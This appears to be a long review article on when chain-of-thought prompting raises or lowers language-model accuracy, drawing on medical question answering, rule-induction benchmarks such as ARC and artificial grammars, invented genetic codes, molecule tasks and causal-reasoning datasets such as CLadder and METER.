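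On PubMedQA, supplying the abstract changed the results more than model size did. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the accuracy of all five models when they had to rely on memory, but with the abstract, three of them showed a clear gain or came close to one. Some scores without the abstract were well below the one in three expected from guessing between "yes", "no" and "maybe". Gemma 3 27B scored only 21.2 percent even with direct answers, so the losses without the abstract may partly reflect a tendency to answer "maybe" rather than faulty medical reasoning.

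Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found clearer benefits in *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*. They gave models long Chinese hospital records and asked which of 22 surgical complications each patient had. For chain of thought, they added a "think" field in which the model explained its diagnosis before giving it. They scored the results by F1, which falls with both missed complications and false alarms. Several general models improved significantly (p < 0.001), while reasoning models showed only marginal, non-significant gains. The paper mentions no worked examples here either.

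Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, also used real clinical text but found the opposite. They tested 95 models zero-shot in nine languages on 87 tasks, including diagnosis, information extraction and summarising. Chain of thought lowered the average score of 82 models. GPT-4o's score fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and no model gained more than 2.2 points. Scores still fell when they tried four other pairs of prompts on four of the models.

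### Why the medical results differ

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 27B gained 3.1 points on MIRAGE in one study and lost 2.4 on the clinical tasks in another. MedGemma 27B similarly gained 1.8 and lost 2.6. Wu and colleagues found that models with lower direct scores tended to lose more, but parameter count predicted the change poorly. One 70-billion-parameter version of Llama lost 8.7 points, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had the largest gain.

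Including the relevant text in the prompt does not guarantee that chain of thought will help. The abstract helped on PubMedQA, but the models that Wu and colleagues tested did worse with chain of thought even when the prompt included the clinical text. On three tasks about diagnosis and the risk of death, another language model checked the reasoning traces and found unsupported claims in 7.7 percent of GPT-4o's traces and in 23 to 28 percent of those from three other models. A clinical expert who reviewed some of the cases noticed that models sometimes treated a patient's past illness as a current one.

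The surgical prompts also contained diagnostic criteria for every complication. To identify acute kidney injury, for example, a model must compare a patient's creatinine readings with a baseline. The task is therefore semi-symbolic, rather like the MuSR mysteries, in that the model gathers evidence from a long text and checks it against a stated rule. Written steps might help more with this than with labelling the drugs and symptoms in a note. But this explanation, like the one for legal argument, was devised after the results were known. Gao and colleagues could test it by running the same models on the same records without the criteria.

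Scoring may also account for some of the difference. For question answering and summaries, Wu and colleagues measured how many words and phrases a response shared with a reference answer, so a correct response in different words could lose points. Some models often failed to produce a valid response after reasoning. One analysis included only models that gave valid chain-of-thought responses more than 90 percent of the time, but the overall comparison had no such limit, so some of the measured loss could be a formatting problem.

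A worked example might help with that, but none of these studies tested one-shot chain of thought. The closest evidence comes from *BRIDGE* (2025), which introduced the 87 clinical tasks and found that five randomly chosen examples greatly improved performance. It doesn't show whether including reasoning in the examples would help.

Medical papers also use the term "chain of thought" for different things. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* (Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 300 mouth lesions from photographs and short case histories. Its first choice was correct in 49 percent of cases with a direct prompt and 55 percent with a "chain-of-thought" prompt, compared with 61 percent for specialists. But the "chain-of-thought" prompt told the model to reason silently and show only its diagnoses. The 6-point difference therefore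 measures the effect of telling the model to think, not of having it write out steps in the response.

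## Inferring a rule from examples: grammars, grids, DNA and molecules

In rule induction, the prompt shows cases that follow a rule, and the model must work out the rule before applying it to a new case. The surgical prompts in the last section included diagnostic criteria, so the model only had to check each record against them. In most published tests, chain of thought lowers accuracy on rule induction, even when the examples contain only symbols.

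### Finding a rule and applying it

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, give an example with three pairs of number lists:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 | 41, 0, 89 |
| 43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22 | 22 |
| 20, 89, 0, 53, 73 | 53, 73 |

The model then has to transform the list 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93. The rule is to keep everything after the first 0, so the answer is 53, 40, 93.

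The first pair alone also fits "keep the second half" or "drop the first three numbers", and only the second pair rules these out. A single pair therefore often fits several rules, and none of the main studies of rule induction below used exactly one. The pairs also contain no reasoning, so they are not worked examples.

In Sprague and colleagues' terms, the question does not include the expression S, so the model has to guess it from the pairs. Written steps help most with execution, which is trivial in this example once the model knows the rule.

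Suppose that a model using chain of thought states the right rule with probability p, and then applies it correctly with probability e. After stating a wrong rule, it still gives the right answer with probability s. Its accuracy is

C = p × e + (1 − p) × s.

If p = 0.3, e = 0.9 and s = 0, accuracy is 27 percent. A model that gets 45 percent right with direct answers would lose 18 percentage points by writing out its reasoning. To break even, it would have to answer correctly about 26 percent of the time after stating a wrong rule.

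Direct accuracy can be higher than p because a model can often continue a pattern that it can't describe. A wrong description can lead to a wrong answer because it becomes part of the input. For example, a model that has written "keep the second half" will probably answer 0, 53, 40, 93.

But models don't always follow the rules they write. On the question above, Llama 3.1 405B wrote a rule about picking out numbers that follow a larger number. Written as a Python function, this rule returns 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model answered 53, 40, 93. The rule also doesn't fit the example pairs.

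### Sixteen models on nine datasets

Zheng and colleagues compared direct answers with chain of thought on 8,594 questions of this kind. They tested 16 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) to Mistral Small 3 (early 2025). Most prompts contained 2 to 14 example pairs, which were the same in both conditions. No prompt contained a worked example, so the chain-of-thought instruction was zero-shot despite the example pairs.

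| Dataset | Task | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transform a grid | 10.0 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| MiniARC | Transform a small grid | 17.1 | 10.4 | −6.8 |
| 1D-ARC | Transform a single row | 41.3 | 34.9 | −6.4 |
| RAVEN | Complete a row of symbols | 17.3 | 7.4 | −9.9 |
| List Functions | Transform a list of numbers | 44.6 | 38.8 | −5.8 |
| SCAN | Turn commands into actions | 62.8 | 60.0 | −2.8 |
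| MiniSCAN | Translate invented words | 20.9 | 17.2 | −3.7 |
| COGS | Translate sentences into a formal language | 19.7 | 14.9 | −4.9 |
| SALT | Translate sentences into an invented language | 37.7 | 34.2 | −3.6 |

*Averages over all models, except that the two Gemma 2 models did not take ARC. Gains come from unrounded averages.*

Direct answers beat chain of thought by 5.10 points on average. Chain of thought did better in only 16 of the 142 combinations of model and dataset. More elaborate reasoning prompts did worse still. One that alternated between thoughts and actions scored 8.02 points below direct answers, and one that simulated a discussion between three experts scored 9.64 points below. On COGS and List Functions, the gap between direct answers and chain of thought widened as the researchers increased the number of pairs from 3 to 15.

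The loss averaged 6.4 points on the four datasets of grids and symbols, compared with 3.7 on the four language datasets. On RAVEN, chain of thought reduced the number of correct answers by more than half. The presence of symbols in a question therefore doesn't guarantee that written steps will help. Sprague and colleagues could reply that these tasks don't meet their definition of symbolic, since there is no agreed method for inferring the rule from a few pairs. That would keep their definition consistent with the results, but someone choosing a prompt would then have to consider what makes a question difficult rather than whether it looks formal.

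The direct-answer baseline relied on an instruction to answer "without any explanation". If some models reasoned anyway, as many did in the tests by Ariel and colleagues, the measured loss is probably smaller than the true loss.

Three reasoning models were also tested on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8 percent, about the same as direct answers from DeepSeek-V3 (26.5 percent), but used nearly 13 times as many tokens. It scored 6.5 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on RAVEN and 6.8 points lower on COGS. o1-mini averaged 18.7 percent and QwQ-32B averaged 13.5 percent.

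### Distance from the examples, or a wrong rule

One possible explanation is the length of the chain of thought, regardless of its content. It puts several hundred tokens between the example pairs and the answer, which might make it harder for the model to continue the pattern. Zheng and colleagues tested this in two ways with six models.

First, they replaced the reasoning with irrelevant text. Before answering, the model had to recite one to eight Shakespeare sonnets, or count down to 1 from a number between 50 and 400. This put roughly 150 to 1,200 tokens between the pairs and the answer. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer, so distance seems to matter. But on MiniARC and COGS, models did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer.

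Second, they took the chain of thought a model had written, used GPT-4o mini to remove any final answer from it, and placed the rest before the example pairs. The same model then answered directly, so it had the same reasoning, but that reasoning no longer came between the pairs and the answer. Accuracy was well above the ordinary chain-of-thought score but below the score for direct answers with no reasoning.

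Together, the experiments suggest that distance causes part of the loss and bad reasoning causes another part, but neither experiment fully isolates its cause. Reciting a sonnet adds distance, but it is also a second task that may interfere with the main one. The moved reasoning refers to examples that the model has not yet reached.

A third experiment tested the two stages of rule induction separately. In the first stage, models saw the pairs and had to state the rule. In the second, they received the correct rule and had to apply it to a new input. The researchers used List Functions, where they could run each stated rule as a Python function, and MiniSCAN, where Qwen2.5-72B judged rules written in words. Its judgements matched human evaluators' 97 percent of the time.

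The rules in MiniSCAN concern invented words. "Synieusk" becomes "flauw", and "synieusk glaently" becomes "flauw flauw flauw". "Glaently" therefore means that the output for the previous word appears three times. Another word, "thrioks", swaps what comes before it with what comes after it.

On both datasets, models were worse at finding rules than at applying them. They succeeded at both stages on 5.32 percent of MiniSCAN questions, but answered 16.65 percent correctly with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Models therefore seem to have reached at least two thirds of their correct answers without finding a correct rule and being able to apply it. However, the stages used separate prompts, so a model may sometimes have found a better rule in its ordinary response. On List Functions, the rate of success at both stages was close to ordinary accuracy.

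Zheng and colleagues conclude that chain of thought mixes two processes: the model states and applies a rule in words, and it also recognises the pattern without words, as it does when answering directly. To estimate how much each contributes, they looked at questions that models got right with chain of thought. Among these, the stated rule was wrong and the direct answer right 7.5 times as often on List Functions, and 3.6 times as often on MiniSCAN, as the rule was right and the direct answer wrong.

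These ratios show that the models' answers were often better than their stated rules, but not which process produced a particular answer. If a model rarely states the right rule, the first kind of case will outnumber the second whatever the process.

The weak stage may also differ between tasks. *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work with the opposite result, in which models proposed rules well but applied them inconsistently.

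### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

People face a similar problem on some tasks. In a 1990 experiment, volunteers watched a video of a bank robbery, and some then wrote a description of the robber's face. Of those who wrote a description, 38 percent later picked out the right face, compared with 64 percent of the others.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used findings like this to predict where chain of thought would fail. They chose six tasks on which deliberation makes people less accurate and adapted them for 2024 language models. The main tests were zero-shot. They limited direct answers to ten tokens, which left the models almost no room to reason in them.

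One of the six tasks was learning an artificial grammar. Each grammar is a small network with a letter on every connection, and a string is valid if its letters follow a path from the start to the end. The network is a finite-state machine, the kind of system that written steps should in theory help a transformer to follow. But that theory assumes that the rules are known, and here the model sees only 15 valid strings and has to decide whether a new string follows the same rules. The researchers asked 4,400 such questions about 100 grammars, and half of the new strings were valid:

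| Model | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | −23.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | −6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 | −2.0 |

*Guessing would score 50 percent. Gains come from unrounded scores.*

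In one trace, GPT-4o rejected a valid string because of a false rule. The 15 examples of valid strings included DGUMQR, FDQXDC and DGBDC, and the new string was DGBDQC. GPT-4o wrote that all the examples had seven letters, although nine of them were shorter. It then found nothing wrong with the letters of DGBDQC but rejected it for having only six. Every pair of neighbouring letters in DGBDQC also appears somewhere in the examples.

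Checking such pairs is a good strategy for these grammars. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason about letter pairs on 440 of the questions, it scored 68.4 percent. This was higher than the 62.5 percent it scored on those questions with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, but still far below the 94.0 percent it scored when answering directly.

The largest drop in the paper, 36.3 points, is from GPT-4o answering directly to the reasoning model o1-preview, which scored 57.7 percent on the same 440 questions. Because these are different models, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The 23.1-point drop when GPT-4o itself used chain of thought is better evidence. That drop barely changed when the researchers sampled answers more randomly, and chain of thought also lowered accuracy on somewhat simpler grammars. On the simplest grammars, GPT-4o scored 100 percent with or without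 it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the exception, since its score rose slightly with chain of thought. But neither of its scores matched the one Claude 3 Opus got by answering directly.

#### Faces, and rules with exceptions

Chain of thought also lowered the scores of all six models tested on matching a photograph of a face with one of five others, though one model's drop was not significant. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0 to 51.2 percent. All five faces fitted the same description of age, hair and eye colour, so describing the face in words did little to help the model tell them apart. In one failed attempt, GPT-4o proposed comparing hairstyles and clothing.

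The clearest example of a tempting but imperfect rule comes from another task, in which a model had to learn whether each of ten vehicles belonged to class A or class B. The model went through the list up to 15 times and was told the correct class after every guess. All the earlier answers stayed in the prompt. One feature, such as "drives on glaciers" or "drives in jungles", predicted the class for 80 percent of the vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly.

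GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get the whole list right when it answered directly and 12.5 when it used chain of thought. The second average counts the many lists it never learned as 15 passes. Its accuracy with chain of thought levelled off at about eight vehicles out of ten, seemingly because it kept applying the general rule and getting the exceptions wrong. Chain of thought also raised the average from 2.3 passes to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus.

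A better instruction eliminated this loss. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate and check whether it had seen the same one before, it learned every list by the second pass, with or without chain of thought. So GPT-4o could do the task while reasoning in writing, but it didn't use a suitable strategy on its own.

#### Where the parallel with people failed

On the other three tasks, chain of thought did not consistently hurt:

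- **Logical contradictions.** People become worse at noticing that two statements conflict if they first explain how both could be true. With chain of thought, GPT-4o improved from 53.2 to 93.9 percent on one set of statements, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2 to 68.2 percent. Liu and colleagues point out that the human participants had no training in logic, whereas the models had plenty of it in their training data.
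- **Tilting cups.** People judge the water level in a tilted cup better if they imagine tilting it than if they reason in words. Models have no physical experience to draw on, and none of the five showed a significant change on 100 questions.
- **Choosing an apartment.** People chose worse when they deliberated over 48 facts that they had each seen for only four seconds. The models had every fact in the prompt and could roughly add up the advantages. When one apartment was clearly best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 81 to 95 percent. Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 43 to 20 percent, but it often failed to return an answer after reasoning.

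The contradiction task requires formal logic and the apartment task requires something like addition, so the gains on both agree with Sprague and colleagues' account. The parallel with people held for three of the six tasks, and using it required judging which human limitations a model shares.

Liu and colleagues argue that their method still finds failures better than chance. They took 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues and drew 100,000 random samples of 50. None had an average loss as large as that of their own 50 results. But those 50 results come from only six tasks, and results on the same task tend to move together, so the test makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

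### Evidence from later models

No one seems to have published a rerun of Zheng and colleagues' datasets or Liu and colleagues' grammar task on models from 2026. In the nearest later test of rule induction, *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Jin, Luo and colleagues showed models short records of games with hidden rules and asked them to state the rules. In one version of chess, for example, a piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

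Most models stated the ordinary rules correctly more than 90 percent of the time. On one of the unusual chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55 and 65 percent, while the reasoning models scored below 25 percent. The reasoning models must have been worse at finding the rule, because the rule was itself the answer and there was no later step that stating it could have disrupted.

Jin and colleagues explain this with an equation for how far a model's belief is from the truth after each step:

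new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise.

Here γ is how strongly the model updates its belief, and α is positive if the step examines something relevant and negative if the step is misleading. Ignoring noise, if γ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, each step reduces the error by 40 percent. With the same γ and α = −0.4, each step increases the error by 20 percent. The equation describes how the error from a wrong assumption could grow, but the researchers assumed the equation's form rather than measuring it.

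Their comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of model size. Two of the four reasoning models had 32 billion parameters and a third was Grok 3 Mini, while the ordinary models were mostly much larger (DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion). OpenAI's o3 is the main exception, so its result is more informative than those of the other reasoning models.

Two studies suggest that newer models can still be less accurate when they reason, though neither tests rule induction. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested simple operations on letters and strings, such as finding the longest string. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with its built-in reasoning off and lower with it on, while reasoning made little difference to Gemma4-31B. In *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), chain of thought lowered average scores by 4.6 percent on locating objects in images and 4.8 percent on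 counting them, consistent with the result for faces.

### An invented genetic code

*On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SIRBench-V1, which tests rule induction in biology and chemistry. Its prompts normally contained five example pairs without reasoning.

Two of the tasks concern the genetic code. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and each group of three, called a codon, stands for an amino acid or marks the end of a protein. ATG, for example, stands for methionine, written M. A model can work out the code from some DNA sequences and the proteins they encode by matching the first three letters with the first amino acid, the next three with the second, and so on.

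But a model may simply remember the real code from its training. Lin and colleagues therefore also made invented codes, in which they reassigned almost all the codons at random. In one task, the model had to translate a new DNA sequence, and in the other it had to write out the code itself:

| Direct answers, five example pairs | Translation, real code (%) | Translation, invented code (%) | Writing out the real code (%) | Writing out the invented code (%) |
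|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.0 | 5.5 | 68.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.2 | 5.7 | 81.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 11.7 | 87.1 | 32.1 |

Most of the success with the real code evidently came from memory. With an invented code, two of the models may have translated no better than chance. The fractional scores suggest that each correct amino acid earned credit, and guessing among 20 amino acids would be right about 5 percent of the time.

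GPT-4.1 correctly wrote that it should read the DNA in groups of three and match each group to one amino acid, so the abstractness of the idea doesn't explain the models' failure. GPT-4.1 then had to work out the matches for about 60 codons from long sequences. Its best initial sets of rules scored only 9 percent even on the example pairs, so most of the matches were presumably wrong. A short computer program would do this part perfectly, which makes the task symbolic except for the need to infer the rule. Lin and colleagues describe their tasks as "beyond equations", but the rule here is still exact.

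### Stating rules and refining them

Lin and colleagues compared four ways of using the example pairs. In implicit induction, the model gives its answer without stating a rule. In explicit induction, it writes a set of rules and then applies them in the same response. A third method samples five such responses and has the model choose the most common answer.

In the fourth method, hypothesis refinement, the model proposes five sets of rules, and the researchers check each set against the example pairs, using a Python program where possible. The model then revises the best set based on its mistakes. This can happen up to three times before the model applies the final rules to the new question.

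| Average score on seven tasks | Implicit induction | Explicit induction | Most common of five answers | Hypothesis refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.53 | 25.95 | 28.40 | 31.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.41 | 28.30 | 31.75 | 33.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.81 | 38.66 | 41.97 | 39.06 |

*The genetic tasks used invented codes.*

Explicit induction scored 4 to 6 points lower than implicit induction for every model and did worse in 17 of the 21 model-task combinations. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' results. Refinement recovered the lost points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

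Lin and colleagues left Gemini's built-in thinking on throughout, so even its "implicit" answers came after a long period of reasoning. For Gemini, the comparison therefore shows only the effect of also having to write out rules in the response.

Refinement seems to work best when the rule is short and a program can check it. In one task, the model sees how a hidden operation changes DNA sequences, for example by reversing every group of seven letters, and has to apply that operation to a new sequence. Refinement raised GPT-4.1's score from 31.4 to 35.6 percent and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 27.3 to 30.1 percent, while Gemini's hardly changed.

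Rules that fit the examples better don't necessarily work on new cases. For translation with an invented code, refinement raised the score of Gemini's best rules from 24.4 to 30.6 percent on the example pairs, but the final rules scored only 10.6 percent on new sequences. For molecule design, Gemini's score rose from 0.92 to 0.97 on the examples but was 0.72 on new descriptions.

### Molecules

The chemistry tasks are closer to questions that have no agreed method of solution. A model has to design a molecule that fits a description, describe a given molecule, predict the product of a reaction, or convert between names, formulas and SMILES, a notation that writes ethanol as CCO. Five example pairs are too few to teach a model chemistry, so these tasks depend heavily on what it learned in training. The rules that GPT-4.1 wrote for designing molecules were mostly general advice, such as identifying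 the required functional groups and outputting valid SMILES.

When models described molecules using several sampled sets of rules, they often produced fragments of chemical notation instead of full descriptions. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which often contained the same notation. With explicit induction, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for describing molecules fell from 67.7 to 54.0, while Gemini's rose from 63.3 to 67.7.

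The chemistry results are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. Each task had only 30 questions, apart from name conversion, which had 30 for each of four conversions. Some answers seem to be missing from the scores. With implicit induction, Gemini scored 54.17 percent on reaction prediction, which is impossible with 30 questions but equals 13 out of 24. With refinement, it scored 32.14 percent, or 9 out of 28. This drop of four correct answers accounts for 3.1 of the 4.75 points Gemini lost on average across all seven tasks.

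The averages also combine different kinds of score. The score for designing molecules measures how similar the model's molecule is to the reference, while the score for describing them is a rating by another language model. Under refinement, Gemini's similarity score for designed molecules fell from 85 to 72, but its accuracy at turning standard chemical names into SMILES rose from 20 to 53 percent.

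## Causal and mechanistic questions

Some causal questions supply a causal graph and probabilities, so a model can calculate the answer. Others only describe a situation and ask what caused it or what would change it. If written steps help mainly with calculation, chain of thought should raise accuracy on the first kind and do little for the second. Published results only partly support this prediction.

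### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three levels. Association is about what tends to occur together, such as whether patients who get a treatment recover more often. Intervention is about the effect of an action, such as giving everyone the treatment. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened if the past had been different, such as whether a particular patient would have recovered with the other treatment.

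A well-known set of medical records gives different answers at different levels. Doctors treated 700 cases of kidney stones with one of two treatments:

| | Treatment A cured | Treatment B cured |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Treatment B has the higher cure rate overall, which answers the association question. But treatment A has the higher rate for both small and large stones. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because doctors mostly used A on large stones, which are harder to cure with either treatment.

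The intervention question is what the cure rate would be if every patient got A, which Pearl writes as do(A). Suppose that stone size is the only thing that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Then the answer weights each cure rate by that stone size's share of all 700 cases:

P(cure | do(A)) = P(cure | A, small) × P(small) + P(cure | A, large) × P(large).

Small stones made up 357 of the 700 cases, or 51 percent. The results are

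A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 83.3 percent,

B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 77.9 percent.

A is therefore the better treatment, by 5.4 points.

The arithmetic is easy once someone has chosen the formula, but choosing it requires knowing the causal graph. Suppose "small" and "large" described the fragments left after treatment instead of the stones before it, and nothing else had influenced the choice of treatment. Leaving large fragments would then be part of what A does, and weighting by size would remove that part of its effect. The overall rates would be the right comparison, and B would be better, even though the numbers are the same in both cases.

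We can't use the table to fully answer a counterfactual question, such as whether A would have worked for a patient with a large stone whom B failed to cure. Out of 1,000 patients with large stones, A would cure about 730 and B about 687. A must therefore cure at least 43 of the 313 patients whom B fails, and it could cure all of them, so the probability that A would have worked is between 14 and 100 percent. It is 14 percent if A cures everyone whom B would have cured, but the cure rates in the table can't confirm that assumption about the treatments.

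### A counterfactual with nothing to calculate

In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected contextual causal questions, which a model has to answer from a passage. In one passage, Pope Celestine refers to the ruler of Cyprus, Aimery, as king in a letter in December 1196 and sets up a Catholic archdiocese on the island the same month. The model has to say what would have happened if Celestine had addressed Aimery only as "Lord of Cyprus". According to the answer key, Aimery would have had to offer the archdiocese greater concessions to secure his legitimacy as king.

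To answer, a model has to judge how much the title mattered to Aimery and what he would have done to keep it. In another option, he immediately seeks a royal title from the Holy Roman Emperor, Henry VI, whose envoys had landed in Cyprus that spring. The answer key marks this option wrong, though it seems about as plausible as the official answer. Two people could agree on every fact in this passage and still choose different answers, which can't happen with the kidney stone question if they accept the same causal graph.

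Li and colleagues distinguish contextual questions, which a model answers from a passage, from commonsense questions, which it answers from general knowledge. The question of why small grains strengthen a metal is closer to the commonsense kind, although it requires more specialised knowledge.

### CLadder and its six-step prompt

*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) describes CLadder, a set of about 10,000 formal causal questions generated from causal graphs and then put into ordinary language. Li and colleagues give an example of this kind of question. A husband has a 77 percent chance of setting an alarm, which rings 76 percent of the time if he sets it and 26 percent of the time if he doesn't. Is it more likely to ring than to stay silent? The probability of ringing is 0.76 × 0.77 + 0.26 × 0.23 = 0.645, so the answer is yes. Knowing about alarms or husbands doesn't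 help, because the story only names the variables.

CausalCoT, the prompt that accompanied CLadder, takes the model through six steps before it answers. It contains instructions rather than worked examples, so it is zero-shot. Applied to the kidney stones, the steps would be:

| Step in CausalCoT | Kidney-stone answer |
|---|---|
| Extract the causal graph | Size affects treatment and cure; treatment affects cure |
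| Identify the type of question | Average effect of a treatment |
| Write the question formally | P(cure given do(A)) − P(cure given do(B)) |
| Collect the relevant data | Four cure rates, and 51 percent small stones |
| Derive a formula that uses only those data | Weight each cure rate by the share of that stone size |
| Calculate | 83.3 − 77.9 = 5.4 points |

CausalCoT raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.03 to 70.40 percent. The result and the model are both old now, but the gain shows that a prompt can help by turning a causal question into a formal one.

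The first five steps of CausalCoT are what Sprague and colleagues call planning, and only the last is execution. "Let's think step by step" leaves the planning to the model, whereas CausalCoT specifies what the plan must contain. The 8.37-point gain comes from the whole prompt, so it doesn't show how much each step contributed. With CausalCoT, GPT-4 still got about three in ten questions wrong, even though every question supplied the information needed for the calculation.

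Formal causal questions can be difficult even without arithmetic. In Corr2Cause, another dataset that Jin describes, a model reads which variables are correlated and has to work out which causal relationships follow. The dataset has more than 200,000 questions, and all 17 models tested on it scored close to random guessing. Training on similar questions helped, but the models failed again when the test questions differed from those in training. These results show that the task was hard for models of the time, but they don't show whether chain of thought helps with it.

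### Four prompts at three causal levels

METER has 4,145 passages, each with a five-option question at each of three levels. At the first level, which Li and colleagues call causal discovery, the model has to find a cause or an effect in the passage, whereas Pearl's first level is association. The other two levels are intervention and counterfactual.

They tested four models with and without chain of thought, and with and without examples:

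| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot direct | Zero-shot chain of thought | Gain (points) | Few-shot direct | Few-shot chain of thought | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal discovery** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 87.92 | 86.46 | −1.5 | 87.01 | 87.94 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.02 | 89.52 | −1.5 | 91.29 | 90.55 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 89.56 | 85.83 | −3.7 | 85.98 | 88.46 | 2.5 |
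| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.24 | 85.15 | −2.1 | 88.40 | 86.76 | −1.6 |
| **Intervention** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 77.96 | 75.14 | −2.8 | 78.61 | 79.45 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.09 | 78.83 | 0.7 | 81.17 | 81.21 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 75.13 | 76.40 | 1.3 | 74.20 | 78.68 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.17 | 79.33 | 1.2 | 80.87 | 77.79 | −3.1 |
| **Counterfactual** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 67.42 | 66.18 | −1.2 | 68.99 | 68.67 | −0.3 |
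| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.51 | 71.08 | 0.6 | 73.78 | 72.44 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 64.47 | 66.29 | 1.8 | 66.32 | 68.62 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.08 | 67.36 | 5.3 | 70.78 | 69.55 | −1.2 |

In the zero-shot tests, chain of thought lowered every model's accuracy on causal discovery, by 2.2 points on average. The passage usually states the answer to causal discovery questions, so they require little reasoning. The average zero-shot gain was 0.1 points for interventions and 1.6 points for counterfactuals, the latter mostly because of Llama. When both prompts included examples, the average gain was within a point of zero at all three levels.

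Many of the individual differences could be noise. If two prompts give different results on 20 percent of 4,145 questions, the 95 percent interval for the gain extends about 1.4 points either way. Llama's zero-shot gain on counterfactuals is well over 1.4 points, but GPT-4o's loss isn't.

Llama's gain from chain of thought also disappeared when the prompt included examples. Chain of thought raised its zero-shot counterfactual score by 5.3 points, but examples without reasoning raised it by 8.7. Adding reasoning to the examples then lowered the score by 1.2 points. Showing Llama what counted as a good answer on the test may have helped more than having it reason step by step.

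These few-shot results may be the closest thing to one-shot evidence on contextual causal questions. Li and colleagues don't state how many examples they used, but the few-shot templates they print contain just one, about a library that closed early because of electrical problems. The worked version goes through all five options and explains what is wrong with each bad one, such as reversing cause and effect or being true but irrelevant. This shows the model how to eliminate the kinds of wrong answer that appear throughout the test.

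Adding worked examples to zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and level. The average increase at each level was between 1.7 and 2.1 points. The examples therefore helped the models use chain of thought, even though chain of thought was barely more accurate than direct answers when both prompts had examples.

The direct answers may also have contained reasoning. The direct prompt is just an instruction to pick one choice, and it doesn't rule out an explanation. Li and colleagues reproduce some of Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning from the few-shot condition that was supposed to have no chain of thought. They don't report the length of the direct answers, so some of the small gains could understate how much reasoning helps.

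For smaller models, the effect of zero-shot chain of thought varied with size but did not improve steadily as size increased. On counterfactual questions, it lowered the score of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 25.9 to 21.0 percent, about the level of guessing. It raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter version from 52.1 to 56.8 percent, but the 32-billion-parameter version gained only 1.7 points.

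#### Problems with the questions

Every level of METER uses the same passages, which makes the levels easier to compare, but the answer keys have different sources. The discovery answers come from causes and effects that people had already marked in the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers to the other questions, and human annotators checked them. Some of the drop in scores from discovery to counterfactuals could therefore reflect less certain answer keys. That probably isn't the main reason, because five students who answered a sample scored 95.8 percent on discovery, 92.8 percent on interventions and 91.0 percent on counterfactuals.

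The discovery answers aren't always right either. One question about the Cyprus passage is why Aimery adopted the title of king around April or May 1196. The answer key gives the Pope's letter as the reason, but the Pope didn't write it until December. The passage mentions the letter as evidence that Aimery was already king, not as the reason he took the title.

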